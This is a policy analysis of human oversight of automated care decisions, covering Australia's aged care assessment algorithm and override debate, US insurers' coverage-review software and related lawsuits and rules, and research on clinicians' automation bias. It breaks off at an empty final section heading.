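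The assessor portal still has a function for overriding the IAT's recommendation, although under the manual assessors may not override it for ongoing home support. An auditor who looked only at the software would miss that restriction. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *My Aged Care Assessor Portal User Guide 7* (2026) includes a section on the function, and assessors who use it must enter a reason. The department planned to monitor its use from the first day and to raise any use outside the guidance with assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts, although it promised to be supportive while people adjusted.

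On 4 November 2025 the Senate referred the new program to its Community Affairs References Committee (*Support at Home Program*). By April 2026 about 800 people had asked for a review of their assessments, according to the analysis in the Hindustan Times, and requests to the Older Persons Advocacy Network for information and advocacy had risen by 50 per cent in three months. The Ombudsman announced his investigation that month. In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), the human rights and age discrimination commissioners supported the investigation and called for human oversight and accessible review.

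The Aged Care Guide, a consumer website, gives the outcomes of 541 reviews. Reviewers affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. Another 215 reviews were withdrawn, and 102 had no legal standing. So reviewers changed 59 per cent of the decisions they ruled on. This rate is high, but it does not measure how often the algorithm is wrong, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a bad result, and a new assessment can change a level simply because the second assessor asked better questions. The withdrawals are also hard to interpret without knowing whether people gave up or got what they wanted some other way.

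Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, has collected over 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Its members earn more when their clients have more funding, and a collection of bad cases doesn't show how often errors occur. But in the *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate inquiry* (2026), the Inspector-General of Aged Care, who has no such financial interest, also lists flaws in the IAT, along with long waits and higher prices, among the problems that are too often hastening older people's decline.

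Anne Ruston, the opposition's aged care spokeswoman, introduced a bill to restore the power to override. It would let assessors change a result they judged inaccurate, require notices to explain how the tool was used, and let people assessed since November 2025 seek reassessment, HelloCare reports. The Australian Greens and independent senator David Pocock co-sponsored the bill. The Greens claimed in *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) that the algorithm consistently underrates people's needs, including those of people with motor neurone disease.

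The Senate passed the bill on 2 July 2026, with only the governing Labor party voting against it. The Weekly Source (2026) reported that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, told ABC radio that morning that he would consult on a different solution. Legislation would allow the assessment delegate to escalate a case to the System Governor. The opposition replied that only legislation would guarantee human review. The bill had not changed the law by late October, when the Ombudsman found that assessors still lacked the authority.

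The department also introduced a function for editing completed assessments, which The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* describes. Assessors can use it to correct wrong answers, but they may also be tempted to change correct answers when the level is wrong. An assessor who cannot change level 3 to level 4 could record that the woman needs more help with dressing than she does. She might then get suitable care, but her record would be false and would mislead anyone who later used it to improve the algorithm. An override would leave the answers alone and record the assessor's disagreement with the level.

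On 16 October the government announced a new way to review some decisions in exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. In late November the Senate committee released an interim report with 19 recommendations, including an immediate change to the law to let clinicians override the algorithms during assessments. The committee also criticised the priority mechanism as inflexible, according to Head Topics' *Senate Recommends Review of Aged Care Co-Payments and Algorithm Oversight*. Labor senators reserved their views for the final report, which the committee has delayed until November 2027.

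### The case for a binding result

The department's main argument is that people with similar needs should receive similar funding. If assessors can change levels freely, a person's funding could depend on which assessor visits. One assessor may raise the level whenever a family objects, while another never does. Families who argue well would probably gain more than people who live alone or speak little English. A binding formula at least prevents this unfairness after the interview.

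A binding result makes the calculation consistent, but it cannot prevent inconsistency in the interview. In February 2026 Rae told Parliament that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input" but relies on it, according to HelloCare. He was defending the role of assessors, but this reliance also limits his claim of consistency. Two assessors who understand "needs some help" differently can put the same person in different levels, even if the software applies the rules correctly both times. To know whether decisions are consistent, the department would have to compare different assessors' answers about the same people.

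The department also argues that funding is limited. An assessor sees only the person being assessed, not the others waiting for care, so he has little reason to hold back. This is a serious argument, but money may not be the main shortage. Head Topics reports that an MP told Parliament the government had underspent by $1.4 billion in the last financial year. Rae attributed the underspend to providers' limited capacity. If care workers are scarcer than money, a higher level for one person does not necessarily take funding from another, though it may still take a worker's time that the other person needs.

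As evidence of testing, officials also cite 22,000 live trials of the IAT's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that informed changes to the classification algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that these trials and the related consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. According to UA.News, he found no meaningful consultation on the current model.

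According to the internal papers, assessors completed 22,002 assessments in the three-month trial in 2023, and the department hired a consultancy, Taylor Fry, to judge whether the data were good enough to build a classification system. Taylor Fry did not review the model. Its opinion mainly concerned a system that would run alongside funding assessments without directly determining funding, and it thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it affect anyone's funding. Its review did not cover whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker. The trial is therefore very weak evidence that the algorithm could safely replace an assessor's judgment about funding, though it is good evidence that the department collected a large dataset.

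The trial also collected little data on some measures. Assessors used the incontinence and depression scales in fewer than 3 per cent of cases each, or at most about 660 people per scale, probably because few people met the criteria for using them. They rarely used the memory tests, including the Kimberley Indigenous Cognitive Assessment, in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. Officials later prepared an answer saying that assessors could not override results for First Nations people and suggesting that they consider culturally appropriate tests instead. That is sensible advice for the interview, but it does not help a person whose answers are accurate and whose level is still unsuitable.

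The 200,000 later assessments can improve the questions and the statistics, but they cannot fill the most important gap, which is evidence that a given level of care, such as level 3, is enough to keep a particular kind of person safe. According to the analysis in the Hindustan Times, the best way to develop such a tool is to assess many people, see what care they need, and then check whether that care led to good outcomes. The analysis found no public evidence that anyone had done this. Instead, experts looked at people's assessment answers and estimated how much support each person would need.

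According to the same analysis, the 11 tests each have some error, and the errors compound when the tests are combined. This is true if the errors are in the same direction, as when a proud man understates every difficulty. If one test overstates his needs and another understates them, the errors may partly cancel. Finding out which happens more often would require comparing the combined results with independent judgments of the same people.

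The absence of AI offers little reassurance, at least until outsiders have the whole formula, because Davy's points about fixed rules in general apply here.

### What the Ombudsman found

Anderson published his 104-page report on 26 October 2026. He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and that public information did not adequately explain how answers produce results. Without more transparency, he wrote, the IAT was a "technological black box". He also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations on automated decisions from the royal commission into Robodebt.

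Some of his findings concern people more than software. UA.News reports that the department had not checked whether all assessors held the required clinical qualifications, and had not ensured that assessment organisations met the quality controls in their contracts. The department also made too little use of complaints to detect faults. These failures weaken its defence, because the algorithm depends on good answers. They also somewhat weaken the case for override, since an unqualified assessor is a poor judge of whether a result is clinically appropriate.

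The most important of the ten recommendations would change the law to let assessment delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. This wording covers the woman whose level 3 result follows the rules but leaves her unsafe, whereas the word "incorrect" probably does not. Anderson also recommended stronger audits, better explanations of how to appeal, and a broad review of the assessment legislation and the rules behind the algorithm.

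The department "noted" the recommendation on substitution without committing to act on it, and pointed to its narrower escalation process for complex cases. The government has separately announced an independent review of the classification and priority mechanisms and expects to publish the report in the first half of 2027.

Orange City Life reports that serious questions had been raised about the algorithm's outcomes, "many of which were inappropriate", but the Ombudsman did not test whether the results were clinically correct, and his investigation cannot show even roughly how many were wrong. It does support criticism of the safeguards, because the department could not show that the results were reliable and had removed the people best placed to notice when they were not. That is a good reason to restore some human power over results, even if the algorithm turns out to be right most of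 the time.

### Override by the assessor or escalation to the department

An override by the assessor or delegate could take effect before the older person receives her notice. Under escalation she has to wait for a second decision, and if this takes six months, a one-level error will have cost her between about $2,650 and $10,000 in funding. If one in a hundred of the 200,000 assessments a year were referred, the department would also receive about 40 cases a week. It would need enough experienced clinicians to consider them properly, or it would have to turn most of them away.

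The assessor also knows more than the delegate or an official in Canberra, having seen whether there is food in the fridge and whether the applicant can get up from a chair without help. The delegate usually has to rely on the file. The official has the same file but cannot ask a colleague in the next room what the house was like. If the file contains little beyond the answers the algorithm has already processed, the official has no new basis for disagreeing with the algorithm's result. Escalation can work only if assessors write down what the questionnaire missed and the reviewer takes it into account.

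The Ombudsman would give delegates the power to override, while the senators want people to be able to intervene at the point of assessment. A delegate has more distance from the family and can compare cases across an organisation, but the assessor has better information. A workable rule might let the assessor propose a different level, with reasons, and the delegate approve it without sending the case to the department.

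Neither the department nor the assessors are fully independent. The department designed the formula, pays for the care and would judge complaints about both, so it has a reason to find that few cases are exceptional. Assessors do not control the care budget, but their employers depend on the department for work, under five-year assessment contracts that ANAO values at $1.5 billion. If contract managers treat every override as a sign of poor performance, assessors will soon stop using the power, whatever the Act allows. Assessors also meet the family, which makes refusing harder for them than for an official who does not.

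Escalation is more consistent, because a single team that sees every disputed case can apply one standard and notice recurring problems. Overrides made across many organisations would vary more. They might also increase spending, because the bill is aimed at results that understate a person's needs, and few families will ask for a lower level.

The department could get much of this benefit without making people wait if it let overrides take effect at once, required written reasons, and had a central team examine a sample afterwards. If one organisation raised levels five times as often as others with similar clients, the team could find out why. This seems a better default than escalation, provided that assessors can recognise wrong results, which is an empirical question as well as a legal one. Escalation would still be useful when the assessor and delegate cannot agree.

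Records of overrides would also help to correct the formula. If the algorithm underestimates the needs of most people with both early dementia and poor balance, each will look like an ordinary case, and they may never get help through a process meant for exceptional circumstances. With a few hundred overrides recorded for the same reason, the department would know which part of the calculation to examine.

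## Clinician review before an insurer refuses care

Australia's home care assessors cannot replace the software's result, whether it is too high or too low. At many American health insurers, by contrast, software may advise on a request for care or approve it without human review, but only a clinician may refuse it.

The best-documented example is care after a hospital stay under Medicare Advantage, in which the federal government pays private plans to cover people who would otherwise use traditional Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over. A plan receives a set payment for each member, so it keeps more money if the member leaves a nursing facility sooner. Plans often require approval before care starts (prior authorisation), and they review a stay again while the patient is still in the facility.

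### How nH Predict affects a nursing-facility stay

naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, handles these reviews for UnitedHealth's plans and for some other insurers. It has a tool called nH Predict. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients. It estimates how long she will stay, how much function she will regain and how much help she will need at home.

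UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's account of what happens next. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, uses the estimate to plan the patient's discharge and help choose dates for reviewing her case. On each date, the coordinator collects records from the facility, then either extends cover or refers the case to a medical director, who is a physician. Coordinators may not refuse care. The company says that only medical directors do so, and that they don't rely on nH Predict when they do.

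Medicare covers a stay in a nursing facility if the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and, as a practical matter, can get it only there. A predicted length of stay cannot establish whether a patient meets these conditions. A patient predicted to stay 17 days may still be unable to get out of bed alone on day 17, or may have been ready to leave on day 12.

Even on the company's account, the estimate can affect who loses cover, because it influences when a case comes up for review. Suppose medical directors wrongly refuse care in one in ten reviews of patients who still need it. A patient reviewed once has a 10 per cent chance of losing her cover by mistake, rising to 27 per cent if she is reviewed three times. An estimate that is too short could therefore do harm even if no doctor saw it. Coordinators can use their own judgment to set other dates, so the risk depends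 partly on whether their managers let them.

### The case against UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. His UnitedHealth plan paid for his care in a nursing facility from 1 to 20 July, then stopped on the ground that more days were not medically necessary. According to the complaint, he had received only two and a half weeks of physical therapy, and the therapist's notes still recorded weakness. His family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died there a year later. His estate is now the lead plaintiff in the suit, which began in November 2023.

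The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth set targets to keep stays within 1 per cent of the days nH Predict projected, and that it disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated. Both allegations rest on reporting by STAT, a health news outlet. If the target applied to each stay, a coordinator would have about five hours' leeway on a 20-day stay. If it applied to the average across her patients, she would have more leeway, but other patients would have to leave early to offset one who stayed a week longer than projected. Either target would give a coordinator who could lawfully approve more days a reason to refer the case instead.

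UnitedHealth denied these allegations in its *Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2025). A company spokesperson described the tool as a guide for families and care providers and said it does not make coverage decisions, according to *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, from Becker's. The company also says that coordinators have not used the tool in any part of prior authorisation since May 2023, which suggests that they did before then. The suit is best known for alleging a "90% error rate", but HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* explains that the figure is the share of challenged refusals that were reversed.

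In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them, but he let two contract claims proceed. UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the court can assess whether the company kept that promise without deciding who deserved more care. The contract claims therefore depend on whether clinicians made the refusals, not on whether the refusals were medically correct.

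The plaintiffs must ask the court to certify a class by 31 December 2026, and the case should be ready for trial in about December 2027 (Elkins, 2026, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*). They want damages for premiums they say were too high for the service they got. In August 2026 they opposed UnitedHealth's attempt to add a late defence based on the rates it had filed with the government (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave*, 2026). Humana members have brought a similar suit over the same tool (*Plaintiffs' First Amended Class Action Complaint*, 2023).

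### Refusal rates and automation

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth Group's insurance business, refused 10.9 per cent of prior authorisation requests for post-hospital care in 2020, 16.3 per cent in 2021 and 22.7 per cent in 2022. The staff drew on more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS.

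UnitedHealthcare was automating parts of its reviews in the same period. In 2021 one of its committees approved a tool that cut the average review by six to ten minutes, although a doctor or nurse still had to verify the main evidence. In tests, another model led to faster reviews and more refusals. According to the committee's minutes, the extra refusals were due to evidence that the first reviewers had missed. That may be true, but to show it, the company would need independent doctors to check a sample of the new refusals.

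The investigators also found a January 2022 presentation in which a coordinator uses nH Predict to determine the "optimal" placement for a patient who is still in hospital. This suggests the tool had a larger role than planning the return home, because a coordinator who has already settled on home care will probably present the case differently to a medical director. The presentation does not show that the tool refused anyone care.

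Software may not be the only cause of these refusals. Humana's refusal rate for requests for long-term acute care hospitals, which treat patients with complex needs, rose by 54 per cent between 2020 and 2022, after the company trained its reviewers on these requests. The investigators could not tell how far Humana used automation to refuse care, but they called the insurers' data troubling whether technology or human discretion was responsible.

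More recent data show a similar pattern. According to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026), the health department's inspector general found that 19 companies refused 12 per cent of requests for nursing-facility admission in June 2024, with rates ranging from 0.4 to 23 per cent. The AHA, which represents American hospitals, reports that naviHealth refused 14 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for insurers that handled requests themselves and 9 per cent for other contractors. It is hard to attribute that gap to nH Predict if, as UnitedHealth says, coordinators had stopped using it for these requests a year earlier.

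Insurers refused a far higher share of requests for other kinds of facility. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* puts the rates at 54 per cent for inpatient rehabilitation and 65 per cent for long-term care hospitals. UnitedHealth says naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either. Cost seems to explain these high rates better than any one algorithm does, and a rule about algorithms would do little about cost.

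### Cigna's review times

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's PxDx system checked whether the tests and treatments on a claim were ones the company would accept for the diagnosis, and doctors signed off on refusing the mismatched claims in batches.

Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple sorting tool that did not use AI and helped it pay for common, low-cost services faster. It said the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. But the patient could still get the bill and might avoid the test next time. What the doctor did also matters more than whether the system used AI. One second may be enough to confirm that two codes do not match, but it is not enough for a doctor to open a patient's record, let alone decide whether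 the patient had an unusual reason for needing the test.

Several lawsuits followed, according to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare hit with class action over alleged use of AI*. In one, the plaintiffs asked a California court on 30 October 2026 to approve a class of 3 million people, according to Hoff's (2026) *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*.

### What the Medicare Advantage rule requires

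The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, issued a rule in April 2023 that has applied to Medicare Advantage cover since January 2024. Under section 422.101(b) of the regulations, plans must follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria. They may add their own criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established, and must publish them with the supporting evidence. Medicare already has criteria for nursing-facility care, so a plan cannot add a rule that ends cover when most similar patients have gone home.

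Section 422.101(c) requires decisions about medical necessity to take into account factors including the patient's medical history and ability to function, her physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. If the plan expects to decide wholly or partly against the patient on medical grounds, section 422.566(d) requires a physician or other suitable health professional with expertise appropriate to the service to review the decision before the plan issues it. Neither section sets a minimum time for the review.

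CMS explained in February 2024 how the rule applies to software. A plan may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will stay, but it may not end her care based on that prediction alone. It must reassess her condition before it sends notice that cover will end. A plan breaks the rule if it uses an algorithm that bases decisions on a larger dataset instead of the patient's own history, her doctor's recommendations and her clinical notes.

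The word "alone" causes difficulty because a medical director who skims the notes and then follows the prediction has technically not relied on the prediction alone. European regulators dealt with the same problem in the word "solely" by asking whether the reviewer had any real influence on the decision. CMS comes close to this test when it requires a fresh assessment, because the plan then needs current facts about the patient.

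### State laws and their limits

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may make that decision, after considering the provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The insurer must let regulators inspect the software and must periodically review its performance. The software may not rely "solely" on a group dataset, but this excludes very little. A model built on millions of other patients could comply by also using the patient's own record.

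Other states passed similar laws in 2025, and differences in their wording could decide a case. Maryland largely followed California. Nebraska's law, in force since January 2026, does not allow AI to be the sole basis for a refusal. Texas forbids insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make a refusal, even in part. Suppose software marks a file "probably not covered" and a doctor reads the file and agrees. Nebraska probably allows this, but in Texas the patient's lawyer could argue that the software partly made the decision. Arizona's law, which took effect in July 2026, focuses on the doctor, who must review each refusal individually, use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

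These laws would have done little for Lokken, because the Medicare Act overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans. Some state-law claims may survive if they do not cover the same subject as the federal standards, according to AGG's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*. Federal law also keeps most state insurance rules from applying to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves.

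In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for a proposal for a federal law that would override many of them. The order cannot by itself repeal California's SB 1120, and the state could argue that SB 1120 regulates insurance, which Congress has long left mainly to the states.

### WISeR: the same design in traditional Medicare

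In January 2026 CMS brought prior authorisation with AI into traditional Medicare through a six-year trial, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. It runs in six states and covers selected services, including spinal steroid injections and skin substitutes for treating wounds. CMS had good reason to check some of these. The average cost of a skin substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*.

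Six technology companies review the requests, and CMS says that any recommendation not to pay must come from an appropriately licensed clinician. However, the companies earn a percentage of the savings from refused claims and face penalties for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates, according to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026). If the share were 10 per cent, a company would earn $200 for refusing a $2,000 injection and nothing for approving it. The company therefore has a financial incentive to refuse claims, even if its clinicians receive a fixed salary.

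Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the pilot's launch. In these first results, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0 per cent and the other services by 19.5 per cent from their earlier levels, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the care patients no longer received was wasteful or necessary.

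Some of that fall may not involve refusals. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports that Bill Curry, who raises cattle in Oklahoma, spent ten hours on the road over two trips to get one injection under the new system. His clinic then asked him to come back to fill in another form, and he has not gone. If he misses his next injection because of this, no clinician will have refused it. A requirement that applies only to refusals does not protect a patient who gives up, but California's ban on delays by software might.

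In the first three months, CMS asked at least four of the six companies for information or a plan to correct problems, according to records described in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in May 2026 that CMS should have submitted the program to Congress before starting it, as Fu reports in *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*.

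### Why approvals get less scrutiny

Cohere Health, which reviews requests in Texas, says its technology only automates approvals and never denies care. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* contrasts this with an estimate by federal and company officials that only 62 per cent of Texas requests succeeded at the first attempt. Both can be true, because the software may approve the easy requests and leave the rest to people.

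It makes sense to regulate refusals more strictly than approvals. A wrong refusal can send someone home before she can climb the stairs, while a quick approval gets her care sooner and saves a doctor's time. Insurers also have a stronger financial reason to catch wrong approvals than wrong refusals. Senate investigators found that CVS tested a model built to "Maximize Approvals" and worried about the cost of what it called "mistake" approvals.

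Software that can only approve requests still affects refusals, because it determines which patients' requests a human reviews. The reviewer knows that every file she sees failed the automatic check, and may assume from the start that something is wrong with the request. The Senate staff warned that reviewers could face pressure to rubber-stamp algorithms even when insurers use them only to approve. Wrong approvals can also harm patients. An unnecessary spinal injection, for example, carries medical risks as well as a cost.

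### Evidence that a clinician decided

An individual review of a nursing-facility patient should cover at least her current condition, what her therapist and doctor recommend, and whether she could actually get the same care at home. The reviewer should then apply Medicare's test to those facts and explain any disagreement with the treating doctor. UnitedHealth told Lokken that more days were not medically necessary and that someone had recommended a safe discharge plan, which it could have told almost any patient.

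Clinician review takes time. naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators and 122 medical directors, roughly 16 coordinators for each doctor. If every coordinator referred one case a day, a doctor working eight hours would have about half an hour for each case. At five referrals a day, the doctor would have six minutes. A company can therefore formally comply with the rule but undermine it by employing too few doctors, without telling them to follow the algorithm.

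A detailed written reason is useful evidence but not enough by itself, because an insurer can train people to write one. One of Humana's lead medical directors wanted changes to the company's templates that would help it "to uphold a denial on appeal". An auditor would also need the computer log, which can show whether the reviewer opened the therapist's notes, how long she spent on them and whether the prediction was on her screen.

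Managers' records matter as much as the patient's file. In its *Order* of 9 March (2026), the Minnesota court told UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the purpose of nH Predict and whether the company designed it to replace physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce documents from its internal AI Review Board and the pay, performance and discipline records of coordinators and medical directors back to November 2017. The court did not require the source code, which seems a sensible priority in a case about who decided, since the code would not show whether a manager had punished a coordinator for approving an extra week of care.

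These records would allow a fairly direct test of whether medical directors really judged each case. If they did, many patients who recovered more slowly than predicted, and whose doctors wanted them to stay, should have kept their cover past the predicted date. A cluster of cover ending around that date would prove little, because an accurate tool would predict many discharge dates correctly.

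## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Laws on automated decisions usually assume that a competent person with enough authority will notice when the software gets a case wrong. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) looked for evidence behind that assumption and examined 41 documents from around the world, mostly laws, bills and official guidance. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 stressed that officials kept their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Their drafters rarely cited evidence on whether people could catch the software's errors. Those who did usually cited it to express doubt, because people tend to rely too much on software.

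Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. A nurse makes an error of omission if she fails to check on a deteriorating patient because no alert sounded, and an error of commission if she treats a healthy patient because of a false alert. Green also found that people often override software when it is right. In several parts of the United States, judges who received risk scores frequently rejected recommendations to release defendants, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

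Green thinks much of the difficulty comes from the job itself. An agency adopts software because it outperforms the staff in some respect, then asks the same staff to check its output. Judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one. If they miss an error, the agency can blame the employee who approved the result, even though managers chose the software. Green would instead require agencies to publish evidence that their form of oversight works, and to get public approval, before they use an algorithm.

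He concludes that people cannot oversee algorithms reliably, but unreliable reviewers may still catch enough errors to be worth having. Much of his evidence comes from courts, police forces and laboratory experiments. But in the example closest to care, an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that staff overrode many of the errors made by a tool that scores reports of child neglect. Those staff may have had information about a family that the tool lacked, as Australian home care assessors often do about a client.

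### What clinicians do with wrong advice

In the best-known experiment in health care, published in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

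Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 and 45.5 per cent correctly. These are large effects, but the study compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it does not show how the same people would have rated the 12 mammograms unaided. Users might also stop trusting a real tool within weeks if it were wrong in 30 per cent of cases.

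A later study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include readings without AI. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. Of the scans on which the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called 63 per cent unremarkable without AI, but only 23 per cent when they saw the false mark. The figure fell from 60 to 47 per cent for moderately experienced readers and did not change for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from 30 readings, and expertise did not fully protect the experts in the mammogram study, so this is weak evidence that expertise protects people.

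AI can also make a reviewer more confident without improving the reading. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they had revised their assessments. When they changed only how confident they were, their main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgment. A supervisor who sees a confident report could easily assume that the trainee had looked at the image again.

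In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether showing hospital clinicians the reasons for a model's result helps them catch errors. They gave the clinicians recommendations from systematically biased models. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that the biased recommendations made the clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and that visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. These explanations show what influenced the model, so they help only clinicians who can tell when something should not have influenced it.

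Citing sources works better on average, but it has a similar weakness. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw a chatbot's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

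The sources mattered most when a physician had been right and the chatbot was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when none of the sources seemed to support the chatbot, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. The numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged whether a source was supportive, so someone already persuaded by the answer may have read the source more generously. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that a plausible reference can lead a reviewer to give up a correct answer.

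Training has not solved the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT. Half received its normal advice, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

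The doctors with normal advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3 per cent for those whose advice contained planted errors. After statistical adjustment the difference was 14 points, averaged over all six cases. If the errors lowered scores only on the three flawed cases, the loss on those was about 28 points. It may have been greater for doctors who read the advice, since only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether bad advice is worse than none.

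Nurses do much of the daily work of responding to clinical software, and they made up most of the participants in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026). The researchers used an online panel to recruit 59 people who said they were registered nurses and nine who said they were physicians. Each participant judged 21 AI recommendations about fictional patients, 11 of which were wrong. They accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16.5 per cent of the right ones.

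The participants trusted the wrong recommendations less but often accepted them anyway. A survey of staff trust in a tool may therefore be a poor guide to how they use it. The study was a pilot, and the researchers did not check the participants' credentials. They also counted 50 missing answers, out of 1,428, as rejections. Diagnosis is not the main work of many nurses, who might do better at a task they know well, such as judging whether a resident can safely get out of bed.

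Wrong advice does less damage when it is rare. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings by pathologists. It attributes harm to a pathologist's adopting the AI's error in 12 readings, or about one in 440. This is more reassuring about the tool than about its reviewers, because the low rate of harm is mostly due to the model being right nearly 98 per cent of the time.

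These experiments measure people's performance at one moment, but their skill may decline as they use AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help find polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of these procedures before the introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, and a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall. If the cause was loss of skill, it is a serious problem for oversight, because a reviewer who can no longer find a polyp herself cannot notice that the software missed it.

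### How the Swedish trial divided the work

The strongest evidence for combining people and AI comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for about 106,000 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

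In the AI group, software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms with higher scores.

Screening found 80.5 per cent of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8 per cent in the standard group. In both groups, 98.5 per cent of women without cancer correctly got a negative result. Cancers found between screenings, which are often ones that screening missed, were slightly rarer with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the result rules out a large increase. Radiologists also had less reading to do.

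Unlike most of the experiments with planted errors, this trial involved real patients and followed them for two years. It therefore provides unusually good evidence of the kind Green demands, at least for this way of working. But it compared two whole arrangements, neither of which used AI alone, so it cannot show how many of the software's errors the radiologists caught, or whether they sometimes dismissed a cancer it had marked. It also does not support removing the last radiologist from low-scoring mammograms, because it did not test that.

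The Swedish trial's design could carry over to other kinds of care. A service that has two people check every assessment might use software to select which ones need the second check. The trial did not test using software to replace a service's only reviewer in most cases.

### When an override makes the result worse

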